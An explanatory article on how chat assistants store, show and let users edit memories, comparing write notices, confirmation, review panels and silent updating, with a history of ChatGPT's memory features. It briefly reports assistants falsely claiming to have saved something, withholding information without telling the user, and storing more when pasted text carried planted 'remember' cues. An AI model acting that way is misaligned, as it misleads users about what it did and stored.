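# Visible memory writes and user-editable memory in chat assistants

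## What assistants remember and where they can show it

Memory in a chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. Someone who mentions a child's nut allergy in March can ask for birthday cake ideas in June and get suggestions without nuts. Assistants differ a good deal in how much of this they show. Some display a message when they store something, some list what they hold on a settings page, and some rewrite a description of the user in the background. How much a user can know and correct depends on these choices and on the kind of information the assistant stores.

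### How a model that starts afresh gets a memory

An assistant's language model produces each reply from the text in its input: the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. A new chat starts with a new input that contains nothing from the old conversation. Software of this kind is usually built to reset after each task, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory.

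Assistants with memory get around the reset between chats because software outside the model saves some text about the user and later places it in the input of a new chat. An early version of ChatGPT's memory did this with a simple tool called "bio". In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported that every conversation began with a description of this tool. To save something, the model sent a message to the tool, and the text of that message appeared in the model's input in future conversations.

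None of this changes the model itself. (Companies may also train models on users' chats, but that is a separate process with its own setting in ChatGPT.) The software saves mostly ordinary text, so a company could in principle show the user all of it, word for word.

### Four kinds of remembered information

The simplest kind is the saved memory, a separate entry that is usually one sentence, such as "User does not own a car". The user can find it in a list and delete it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that saved memories stay until someone removes them, whereas details that ChatGPT draws from past chats can change over time. Claude's current memory is similar to saved memories, though it files what it stores under topics that the user can open, edit or delete.

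A synthesized profile is a prose description of the user that the system writes from many past chats and keeps revising. None of its sentences has to match anything the user typed.

An assistant can search past chats without keeping a description of the user. When a new question calls for it, the system looks up relevant passages in the user's old conversations. It has no separate storing step, so it can show only the lookup. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, such a search appears in the conversation as a visible step.

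Users can also write instructions for the assistant, which ChatGPT calls custom instructions. Because users write these themselves, they know what they contain. The distinction between instructions and saved memories is not always clear. Gemini's form for saved information accepts both facts, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", and instructions, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes". Both examples come from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

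*A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of how developers configure AI companions and assistants, found that some systems store what the user said, while others also store what the system concluded about the user. GAIA, one of the systems studied, accepts only the user's own statements as evidence so that it does not come to treat its guesses as facts. Users can check a stored statement against what they remember saying, but they may be unaware of the system's conclusions until they read them.

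### One remark, four places to show it

Suppose a user asks what to do with leftover rice and adds, "I'm vegetarian now." The system first has to decide whether to remember this. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes a research voice assistant, separates lasting facts ("I usually spend forty dollars") from conditions on the task at hand ("Only sixty tonight"). "I'm vegetarian now" sounds like a lasting fact. If the user had instead said "Vegetarian tonight, my sister is coming," a system that stored this as a lasting fact would recommend vegetarian meals for months. If the system judges correctly, it drafts the entry "User is vegetarian". A designer can make this memory write (storing, changing or deleting information for later conversations) visible at four moments.

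Before saving a memory, the assistant can show the user the proposed sentence and ask whether to save it. If she still eats fish, she can say so before the wrong version is saved, and if she would rather the assistant not remember her diet at all, she can decline. The assistant doesn't have to ask every time. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a gate called FENCE, in which users choose categories of information once. The system then keeps conversations that touch those categories out of memory, though the current chat can still use them, and the user can override the rule case by case.

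When the assistant saves a memory, it can show a write notice, such as ChatGPT's "Memory updated". The entry already exists by then, but the user can undo it. If the notice includes the entry's text, such as "User is vegetarian", a user who also eats fish can see right away that the entry is incomplete. If it says only "Memory updated", she has to click through to find out what changed. The notice should also be true, because a model can output "I'll remember that" even when nothing was stored. In *Jarvis*, the assistant reports a save only after the software has verified that the write succeeded.

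Afterwards, the entry can appear in a review panel, a settings page where the user can read, correct or delete what the assistant has stored. She can change "vegetarian" to "vegetarian, eats fish" there, even a year later. But she has to open the page herself and trust that it is complete. ChatGPT's memory summary may be incomplete, since OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes it as a high-level view that can omit details.

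In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tried to measure the gap between what assistants store and what they show users. They invented two users with 83 personal attributes each, had them chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, and then probed what the assistants had kept. On average, the memory that users could see contained about 20% less information than the assistants had stored. A panel that shows the vegetarian entry may therefore leave out other information the assistant has stored.

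The last opportunity to show a memory comes when the assistant uses it. A source label is a mark on an answer showing which remembered information contributed to it. Our vegetarian asks for dinner ideas in a later chat, gets a chickpea curry, and finds "Your saved info" among the sources at the bottom. The label helps her catch an error when it affects an answer, without opening the settings. But an entry produces no label until an answer draws on it, so she may discover an error late. Google also warns that Gemini sometimes displays the "Your saved info" label incorrectly, and OpenAI cautions that the sources under a ChatGPT answer may not show every factor that shaped it.

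Memory can shape an answer without a label to show it. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, discovered this by accident when he gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asked it to put the dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. ChatGPT didn't tell him that he had mentioned the town before until he asked about the sign. The influence of a remembered diet is harder to notice, since a vegetarian recipe may not seem unusual.

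### Switches that limit memory

All of this requires memory to be on. Opt-in memory stays off until the user turns it on. The common arrangement is opt-out, where memory is on by default and the user must find the control that stops it. Of the seven assistants whose memory Jarin and colleagues surveyed, only Mistral's had it off by default. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, but storing topics such as health or religion is opt-in.

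If a ChatGPT user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may draw new information from chats still in the history. Claude users can pause memory, and conversations held during the pause stay out of memory even after the pause ends.

A user can keep a single conversation out of memory by using temporary chat, which Anthropic calls incognito chat. If the user had made her remark there, the assistant would have suggested a meatless use for the rice but stored nothing, so it might suggest chicken the next week. Xu and colleagues point out that the user has to choose this mode at the start, so it cannot help someone who realizes halfway through that she has said more than she wanted stored. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat may still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" beforehand, and saving the chat turns it into a regular one that memory can draw on.

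### When there is no single entry to announce

The vegetarian example has been simple so far because one remark produced one sentence. In a synthesized profile, remarks and sentences no longer match one to one. After fifty chats, the user's profile might read: "Cooks most evenings, prefers quick meals, often asks about chicken." After her remark about the rice, the next revision might read: "Cooks most evenings, prefers quick meals, has been moving toward vegetarian food." The revision replaces the clause about chicken with one that is vaguer than what she told the assistant, which was that she is vegetarian.

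Willison used a prompt to make ChatGPT print the profile summary it was adding to his chats. One paragraph on cooking combined mentions of a spicy sauce, cocktail experiments and prickly pear syrup from conversations over several months. Other lines recorded things he had never said, including his average message length and the share of his recent messages that counted as "good interaction quality".

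Each form of visibility works less well for such a profile. The assistant may revise it in the background after the chat has ended, when there is no conversation where it could ask for confirmation or show a notice. The revision may also not be prompted by anything the user said. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes ChatGPT's background process, gives the example of a memory that changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" because time has passed. If the assistant showed a notice for every such change, most of the notices would be unhelpful, and one that read only "profile updated" would give the user almost no information.

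A system could still show profile changes by keeping each version and marking the words that differ, as programmers do with code. *Metaphors for Memory* (Kim, Famelis and Arawjo, 2026) explores software version control as one model for memory interfaces. Without such marking, users have to rely mainly on the review panel to find and correct changes. In ChatGPT's memory summary, a user can highlight a passage and enter a correction, so the user in our example could replace "moving toward vegetarian food" with "vegetarian". But she would first have to notice the vaguer wording, and nothing would show her when it appeared or which chat it came from.

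### Who started the write, and who heard about it

Discussions of memory often confuse who started a write with whether the user learned of it at the time. The user may ask for a write ("remember that I'm vegetarian"), or the assistant may save a remark unprompted, which is a system-initiated write. If the user doesn't learn of the write at the time, it is a silent update. ChatGPT can save "I'm vegetarian now" without being asked and immediately display "Memory updated", which makes the write system-initiated but not silent. An assistant could also save something at the user's request and show nothing.

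*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them on its own initiative. Ding and colleagues cite this figure as the share of entries that the system created "silently", but it shows only who started the writes. Measuring how many were silent would require a record of which notices appeared on users' screens.

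It isn't always clear who started a memory write. People paste emails and notes into assistants, and those texts contain phrases like "remember" and "save this", which have the form of requests to remember. Jarin and colleagues planted such cues in material pasted by a user who wanted help with an email. Copilot stored 25% more personal attributes and Claude 15% more than in conversations without the cues.

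### Three things "forget" can mean

Suppose the user goes back to eating meat, or gets tired of hearing about her diet, and types "forget that I'm vegetarian". She might want the assistant to delete the memory, delete the chat in which she said it, or stop bringing it up, which are different operations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* that control through ordinary language is often ambiguous, as it is here.

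Deleting the saved memory "User is vegetarian" leaves the old conversation in her history, where an assistant that searches past chats can find the remark again. In ChatGPT, deleting only the chat leaves the saved memory in place, and OpenAI advises users to delete both. Claude's current memory works the same way. In Claude's older synthesized summary, which some Enterprise customers still have, deleting a conversation also removes what it contributed, so users who switch between the two versions may expect the wrong result.

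ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete the information or its source. This may suit someone who still wants vegetarian recipes without a comment on her diet each time. But it can mislead someone who wants the information deleted, because she can't tell from the assistant's silence whether it has been.

Ding and colleagues note that a deleted fact may survive in logs, summaries and other derived copies. After a full deletion, all five assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested still disclosed some of the invented users' attributes, though far fewer than before. Delay might explain part of this, since OpenAI says deletions take time to spread through its systems.

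A remark can also leave traces in records the system stores later. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) built an experimental memory into Google's open model Gemma 3 and deleted the stored records of chosen exchanges. A test could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held those records, and Ramesh notes that an exchange may already have influenced the records that remain. A written profile can have the same problem, since deleting the word "vegetarian" can leave behind a line about the user's interest in meatless cooking.

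## Arguments for announcing, confirming, reviewing or silently updating

Long before chat assistants had memory, software designers had to decide what a program should do when it could only guess what its user wanted. An assistant that saves memories faces the same problem. It can announce a memory write, ask first, list it in a panel or make it silently, and there is a serious argument for each.

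### When to act, ask or do nothing

When a user says "I'm vegetarian now," an assistant can't be sure she wants it remembered. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz proposed handling this kind of uncertainty by comparing the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. His test system, LookOut, estimated how likely a user was to want to schedule something based on each email she opened. It did nothing if this was unlikely, asked her if it was moderately likely, and opened her calendar and filled in an appointment if it was very likely.

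Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the software acts and whether the user wants it to. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, L the loss from acting when the user doesn't, and q the probability that the user does. Acting is better than doing nothing when qB > (1 − q)L, or q > L/(L + B). If an unwanted memory does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the assistant should save a memory only when the probability that the user wants it saved is above 90%.

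A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but slower than taking a wanted action immediately. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the action falls between a lower threshold for asking and a higher one for acting. Both thresholds depend on the circumstances. For instance, an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is deep in another task, so the software should be surer before it acts. LookOut also let users set both thresholds.

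The voice assistant in *Jarvis* uses such a threshold. It writes to the user's profile only if its model assigns a score of at least 0.8 to the possibility that the speaker is explicitly stating a lasting fact or asking it to remember one. Horvitz pointed out that even a threshold a designer simply picks implies a judgment about how much harm or benefit a write brings. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.8 treats a wrong write as four times as bad as a right one is good.

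Another of his principles is that users need a quick way to stop the software when it guesses badly. LookOut's users could see when to stop it, because a calendar that opened at the wrong moment was visible on the screen. A mistaken memory write changes nothing the user can see at the time, so she can't reverse it unless she is notified.

### Notices and habituation

A write notice reaches the user when she is best able to judge the entry, because she still knows what she said and meant. If the assistant has stored "User has a bad knee" and the bad knee is her father's, she can fix the entry in seconds. Six months later, she may not remember the conversation at all.

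Checking late causes a similar problem when AI agents carry out long tasks. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise such agents. Those who found a wrong result at the end typically went back through the whole history to locate the mistake, and seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. A participant interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted to be able to check memory too, and asked to be told "what memory was replaced".

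This argument assumes that the assistant saves memories while the user is still there. *PersistBench* (2026) gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that extracts memories at each turn, and Claude as one that does so at the end of a session. If the assistant saves a memory at the end of a session, it can't notify the user until their next visit, when some of the context has gone.

The main objection is habituation, which means that people respond less to something the more often they see it. Habituation can also spread to things that look similar. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reported an online experiment in which people who had become used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and complied with it less. The size of the effect depended on how alike the notification and the warning looked, and fatigue did not explain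 it. A later article, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, reported three more experiments, two of them in the field and one using brain imaging. Changing how the warnings looked or how people had to respond to them reduced the carry-over.

These experiments were about security warnings, which require more effort from the user than memory notices do, but the design lesson seems to apply to both. If "Memory updated" looks the same for "prefers metric units" as for "has epilepsy", a user who sees a month of notices about units will learn to ignore them all, including the one about epilepsy.

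### Confirmation and the setting where something was said

Confirmation makes storage a choice: if the user ignores the request, the assistant saves nothing.

A user may still need to agree before the assistant saves something she told it herself. One reason comes from contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum presented in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and that many privacy researchers have since taken up. It holds that information should flow by the norms of the setting where someone shared it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) divides such a norm into five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", or the condition on which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality. Because the aim is not secrecy, a patient loses no privacy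 by describing her symptoms to a doctor, but she does if the doctor passes them to an advertiser.

Memory can break such norms even though the company receives nothing new. Suppose a user mentions her depression while asking about a drug's side effects, and a month later asks for help with a job application. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that someone in her position shared the detail for health advice and expected it to stay in that context. The assistant obtained the information legitimately, and the harm comes from moving it to another context. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites a 2025 test, CIMemories, in which leading models used or revealed remembered details where they didn't belong at rates of up to 69%.

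Asking the user to confirm a memory also keeps the assistant from mistaking her silence for agreement. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches. The user accepts in one version and moves on without answering in the other. When a matching case comes up later, the assistant should act in the first version and ask in the second. Across four lightweight models with various memory systems, the best combination got both right in only 23% of pairs. Adding the assistant's old proposals to memory without recording whether the user had accepted them made things worse, and one model went from carrying out 26% of the ignored proposals to 53%. An assistant could also mistake silence after a memory notice for agreement, when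 the user may never have seen the notice.

The drawback of confirmation is that it interrupts the user. A user who asked about leftover rice now has to decide whether the assistant should save a fact about her diet. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for personal recall, distinguishes unhelpful answers from unhelpful interruptions. An unhelpful answer to a user's question does little harm because she can ignore it and ask again, but an unhelpful interruption disrupts whatever she was doing. A confirmation request nearly always interrupts the user in this way.

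Frequent confirmation requests also weaken the claim that users are choosing what is stored. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who approve the actions of AI assistants described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

One response is to ask users only about the entries that matter. Participants in *MemoSync* (2026) wanted fewer repeated confirmations of preferences they had already stated. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) proposes a memory system that flags health and financial facts for reconfirmation when they don't fit what it has stored, and Claude's notices for sensitive topics rest on a similar idea. Someone still has to decide which topics are sensitive, and "vegetarian" may be trivial for one user and a sign of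 religion for another.

### Panels that few people open

A review panel doesn't interrupt the user, who chooses when to look and can deal with many entries in one sitting. She can also spot what no single notice would show her, such as two entries that contradict each other, or forty harmless ones that together describe her in some detail.

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, made the fullest case for this kind of access, well before chat assistants. She worked on user models, the descriptions of people that software keeps in order to adapt to them, and argued that these should be "scrutable". In ERCIM's *Human Computer Interaction*, Kay describes a way of storing a user model so that the interface can explain what the system believes about the user and the sources of those beliefs. A bare list of memories would not meet that standard, since an entry such as "Moving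 toward vegetarian food" would need a link to the remark about the rice.

The link matters most for conclusions the system drew itself. Nissenbaum discusses the case of the retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from their purchases. She argues that permission to hold purchase records doesn't extend to inferring a pregnancy from them. Similarly, a user might approve fifty entries one at a time and still object to the paragraph an assistant writes from them. A panel that includes the paragraph at least lets the user find it.

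However, users have to seek out an inspectable profile to see what it contains. Kay and Marek Czarkowski built a web tutor that adapted its lessons to a profile, and students could inspect both the profile and its effects. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that 113 students registered for a field trial. Of these, 29% explored the adaptive features, and 27% of that group, or about nine students, checked what the system had included or left out. After two redesigns, the researchers gave five people tasks that required the system's explanation of its adaptations. Three needed help to find the link to it, one found it alone, and the fifth saw it only because of a browser fault.

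Both tests are about twenty years old, and the second was very small. But the tutor's profile was a short list of questions that the students had answered themselves, so it was much easier to inspect than anything a chat assistant writes. Most of the five could interpret the explanation once they reached it, so the difficulty was mostly in reaching it. Reading a panel carefully also doesn't reveal what it leaves out, which Jarin and colleagues estimate is a good deal.

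### The case for updating silently

One argument for silent updating is that users have limited attention and most memory writes are dull. A more interesting one is that people rarely say when an old fact has expired. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later asks for advice about a broken leg. She never mentions the commute again, yet the assistant should stop recommending bike routes. If its memory changes only when she edits or approves something, it will stay wrong, because she has no reason to think of updating it. OpenAI defends ChatGPT's background updating on similar grounds. Users also notice stale memories. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, described a companion remembering a cold from weeks earlier.

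All this assumes the system revises its memory well. Chao and colleagues tested this with 400 such scenarios. They asked models directly whether the old fact still held, asked questions that wrongly assumed it did, and made requests whose right answer depended on the change. The best existing model they evaluated, in the spring of 2026, was right 55.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but under silent updating, users have no easy way to learn how often their own assistant gets it wrong.

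Users may not be able to spot the error from the answers either. According to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an outdated memory can still influence an answer even when the model recognizes the newer one, and the answer may look mostly correct. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows that an innocent entry can also do harm. Its tests kept the question and the user's saved facts the same and changed one belief about the user, for example by adding "Prefers short, simple answers". With that preference in memory, assistants left out information the user needed for her decision without telling her they had done so. She would see only the kind of short answer she likes, so she would have no reason to correct the memory, and the company would get no signal that anything was wrong.

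### A cost model in seconds

A designer can weigh a small, certain nuisance against a rare mistake by measuring both in seconds of the user's time. Zhou and colleagues did this for AI agents, counting the time to check a result, find the error, correct it and redo the work. Checking at points chosen this way cut task time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of 48 participants preferred it. A much simpler version works for memory. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

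Suppose a new entry has a probability p = 0.1 of being bad, a bad entry does h = 100 seconds of harm if nobody corrects it, and correcting it takes 10 seconds. Silent updating then causes an average of ph = 10 seconds of harm per write.

Suppose 10% of memory entries are bad, and each loses the user 10 seconds if caught and 100 if missed. A silent update then has an expected loss of 10 seconds. If a notice takes 2 seconds of attention and leads the user to catch 30% of bad entries, the expected loss is 2 + 0.1 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100) = 9.3 seconds. If the user has stopped paying attention and catches only 10%, it rises to 11.1 seconds. A confirmation that takes 5 seconds and stops 40% of bad entries has an expected loss of 5 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 11 seconds.

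For a sensitive entry, such as a diagnosis that could surface in a job application, let h be 1,000.

| Design | Ordinary entry (h = 100) | Sensitive entry (h = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update | 10 | 100 |
| Notice, user catches 30% | 9.3 | 72.3 |
| Notice, user catches 10% | 11.1 | 92.1 |
| Confirmation, user stops 40% | 11 | 65 |

For ordinary entries, the options differ little, and their ranking depends on whether users notice the announcement. Announcing an update beats silence only if users catch more than about 22% of bad entries. For sensitive entries, a catch rate just above 2% is enough for announcing to beat silence, but confirmation beats both unless announcements lead users to catch more than about 37%. With the catch rate at 30%, silence is best when h is below about 77 seconds, announcing is best between 77 and 270 seconds, and confirmation is best above that. The result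 resembles Horvitz's thresholds, except that here the stakes (h) vary and the probability stays fixed.

The table treats each write separately, which is unrealistic because users pay less attention to notices as they see more of them. For example, if the assistant announces nine ordinary writes and one sensitive one, and the user catches only 10% of the bad ones as a result, the total is 192 seconds, slightly worse than the 190 seconds for announcing nothing. If the assistant announces only the sensitive write and the user's catch rate for it recovers to 30%, the total falls to about 162 seconds. Asking the user to confirm that write instead reduces the total to 155 seconds.

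The same calculation works for a panel. If reading an entry takes 2 seconds and a careful reader catches 60% of the bad ones, the total for an ordinary entry is 6.6, lower than any figure in the table. But if only one user in ten ever opens the panel, the average is about 9.7. Even that is too low, since it leaves out any harm an entry does before the user reviews it.

### What the seconds leave out

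The model includes bad memories but leaves out good ones that go unsaved because people close the confirmation prompt without reading it. If confirmation loses a fifth of the good entries, and each would have saved the user 50 seconds, that adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 50 = 9 seconds per write. Confirmation's total is then 20 seconds for an ordinary entry and 74 for a sensitive one, where it is now slightly worse than the notice, at 72.3.

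The effect on trust is harder to estimate. A user who finds one entry she didn't know about may stop telling the assistant anything personal or switch memory off, a loss out of proportion to that entry. Frequent notices could have the same effect by reminding her that the assistant is keeping a record. Experiments are needed to find out how often either happens.

The model's most serious omission is consent. It counts asking the user as a loss of five seconds and storing an accurate fact without asking as no loss. Anyone who thinks people have a right to decide what a company keeps about them will reject that accounting. Recording a user's depression without asking can wrong her even if the record is accurate, and saving her time doesn't make up for it.

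Nissenbaum's theory only partly supports this objection. She rejects talk of trading privacy for utility, but she also treats consent as one transmission principle among many rather than the test of privacy. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she criticizes notice and consent for assuming that people can understand every relevant fact when they choose. A user who taps "Save" under a sentence about her depression isn't thinking about a job application she will write next month. On Nissenbaum's view, the assistant should keep the diagnosis out of that application whatever the user tapped, and it may not need to ask before recalling her diet when the user wants a recipe.

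## ChatGPT: from announced saves to background updating

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of short entries. OpenAI later added a message that appeared when the list changed, and ChatGPT now mostly revises a profile in the background. OpenAI's posts, help pages and release notes are the best record of what users could see at each stage, but they describe how the company meant the interface to work and don't show how many users noticed these features.

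### A list, then a message about the list

OpenAI began testing memory on February 13, 2024, with a small portion of free users and paying Plus subscribers. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. In one OpenAI example, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for her birthday card.

Testers could read the entries on a settings page, delete them individually or all at once, and turn memory off. They could also ask ChatGPT what it remembered. But OpenAI's announcement didn't mention a notification when ChatGPT saved an entry, so the parent would have learned about the jellyfish entry by opening the settings, asking ChatGPT, or seeing the suggestion for the card.

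On September 5, 2024, OpenAI announced that memory was available to free, Team and Enterprise users as well as Plus subscribers. It also said that, because of feedback from the test, ChatGPT now notified users when memories were updated. The message read "Memory updated", and hovering over it showed a "Manage memories" link to everything ChatGPT had stored. OpenAI didn't publish the feedback, so it is unclear whether testers had found wrong entries or just disliked not knowing when memories changed.

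The notice suited the older system, in which each write through the "bio" tool added or changed a separate entry during the conversation.

In 2026, OpenAI wrote that this system had needed strong cues before it saved anything, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. That is hard to reconcile with the jellyfish example, or with Dash's finding that the system had initiated 96% of the entries in his sample. OpenAI's help pages are also inconsistent. One defines saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, while another also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. The difference matters because users who ask for a save expect one, but when ChatGPT saves a passing remark, the notice may be the only sign that it did so.

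### The whole chat history

On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved list, first for Plus and Pro subscribers. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI's personalization lead, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, compared the first version of memory to a notebook for jotting things down and described the new one as more automatic. OpenAI later said the April update was the first version of "dreaming", its name for a background process that curates memories from the chat history. Background updating therefore started more than a year before the June 2026 release that made the name familiar.

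OpenAI announced the feature in a log-in message, which Search Engine Journal showed, with a link to an FAQ and a button for a demonstration. Each user saw the message once, and it explained only that ChatGPT would now learn from her chats. The "Memory updated" notice still covered only the saved list, so from April 2025 a user who hadn't seen it for a month could no longer reasonably assume that ChatGPT had stored nothing new about her.

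Whether users had to agree to the change depended on where they lived. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus and Pro users outside Europe got the new version automatically if they already had memory on. In the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, it arrived in May 2025 and was off by default. On June 3, OpenAI gave free users a lighter version that drew on recent conversations. Europeans saw a prompt to turn it on, and everyone else with memory enabled received it automatically. People who had already turned memory off stayed opted out. For those who had left it on, the setting they had chosen when memory was a list of sentences now covered their whole chat history.

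In October 2025, OpenAI introduced automatic management of the saved list for Plus and Pro users, which moved less important entries to the background so that the list wouldn't fill up. It judged importance partly by how recent a detail was and how often the user talked about the topic. Users could see which entries had priority, change the ranking, turn off automatic management, and restore earlier versions of the list. In January 2026, ChatGPT began showing the past chats it had used to answer a question as sources under the answer.

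### Dreaming

In the memory system OpenAI released on June 4, 2026, ChatGPT remembers mainly through a synthesized profile that is revised in the background. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes what the user sees as prose sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. ChatGPT can remember things without being asked. Depending on the user's plan and region, its memory can also use her files and connected apps such as Gmail.

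OpenAI justified the change by saying that saved entries went stale, that users had to update them by hand, and that they could contradict each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's example of a user whose list contains both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Both were true when ChatGPT saved them, but nothing in the list connects them, so a later answer might recommend a long run. A system that reads the chats together can infer that the injury has probably interrupted the training.

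Its example of staleness is a user who travels to Singapore, returns home to California, and asks for takeout places that are still open. With the old memory, ChatGPT calculates that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests McDonald's delivery there. With dreaming, it has already updated its memory of the trip to the past tense, and it looks for restaurants near her home.

This is an improvement, but it can also introduce errors. If the user cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, a revision triggered by the passage of time might record that she had gone to Singapore. The old system would have kept an outdated entry, but that entry would have recorded something she said.

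In OpenAI's sample answers, ChatGPT often states what it is assuming. The takeout answer first names the user's neighborhood as the starting point, and a Singapore itinerary steers her away from food courts because she dislikes "cramped solo seating". If she doesn't dislike it, she can say so immediately. Stating assumptions is helpful, but OpenAI doesn't promise that ChatGPT will do it, and Willison's "Half Moon Bay" sign is an example of what can happen when it doesn't.

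### What the evaluation scores measure

OpenAI tested the memory of its Plus and Pro versions on three tasks. In the first, the model had to recall a fact about the user, such as which camera she owns when she asks what would fit "my photography setup". The second tested whether it followed the user's preferences, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third used questions whose right answers had changed as time passed. OpenAI published the results as charts, and the figures below come from The Decoder and from Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Neither outlet gives a 2024 score for the third task.

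| Task | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories plus early dreaming | 2026: new dreaming system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The gains are large, and the biggest one since 2025 is in staying current, the problem OpenAI most wanted to solve. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether it used the same language model for all three years. If it didn't, some of the improvement may come from better models rather than better memory.

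All three scores measure how useful memory is to the model's answers. They don't show whether users know what ChatGPT has stored, or whether they can find a wrong detail and fix it. A system could score 100% on every task without showing users any of what it has stored. To measure awareness, OpenAI would have to ask people what they think ChatGPT knows about them and compare their answers with what it has stored. To measure control, it could plant an error in the profile and see how many people find it and how long they take.

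The preference score comes closest to measuring control, because OpenAI counts instructions like "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences. It is unclear how many of the test questions involved such instructions. ChatGPT could also follow an instruction about Stan without letting the user see what the profile contains about him.

The scores are relevant to user awareness because they show how often there might be something to correct. The 2026 system still failed about a quarter of the time-sensitive questions and more than a quarter of the preference questions. In some of those failures, the memory may have been correct but the model ignored it, and the test questions were presumably harder than everyday chat. Even so, errors seem common enough that users would benefit from knowing when the profile changes.

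### Whether any write notice survives

In 2026, OpenAI still promised to notify users of memory changes, but only for the older kind of memory. *Your Year with ChatGPT*, an OpenAI FAQ about an end-of-year recap, was updated around June and said that ChatGPT tells users when it "saves or updates a saved memory". This wording covers separate entries but not the profile.

As of late October 2026, the help page describes no notice when ChatGPT saves or updates a memory. OpenAI explains there that improved memory "continually updates" a summary of relevant context, and that users can find out what ChatGPT remembers by reading the summary, checking the sources under an answer, or asking ChatGPT. The June release notes mentioned a notice inside the product telling users that the new system had reached their account. Like the log-in message of 2025, that notice announced the feature rather than individual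 memory updates.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have added a notice since. Its release notes up to October 30 don't mention a notice for changes to the profile, and neither do the later entries, up to December 2, that Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* collects from OpenAI. Most likely, the improved system updates silently, and "Memory updated" survives, if at all, only for users who have saved memories. This is an inference from documents, and ChatGPT may still display something when a user explicitly says "remember this". Someone with an account could quickly check that.

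OpenAI has built similar records for other parts of ChatGPT. Since September 2026, users have been able to view a security history that lists the time and device for each sign-in and change to security settings. The December 2 release added an Activity view for "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, which shows what an agent is working on and what it has done. A log of changes to the memory profile would let users see when "vegetarian" became "moving toward vegetarian food" without interrupting them. The saved list has a version history on some plans, but OpenAI describes none for the summary.

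### The summary, the sources and "Don't mention this again"

Users of the improved system can correct the memory summary by highlighting a passage, typing a correction into a box at the bottom of the page, or telling ChatGPT in a chat that something is wrong. They can also use the summary to say which topics ChatGPT should bring up, and when.

OpenAI acknowledges that the page doesn't contain everything, a point Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* stressed in its headline. According to OpenAI, the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, that are "unsuitable for the summary", or that come from sources it doesn't display individually. The company doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. Sensitive facts are an obvious possibility, and users would most want to check those.

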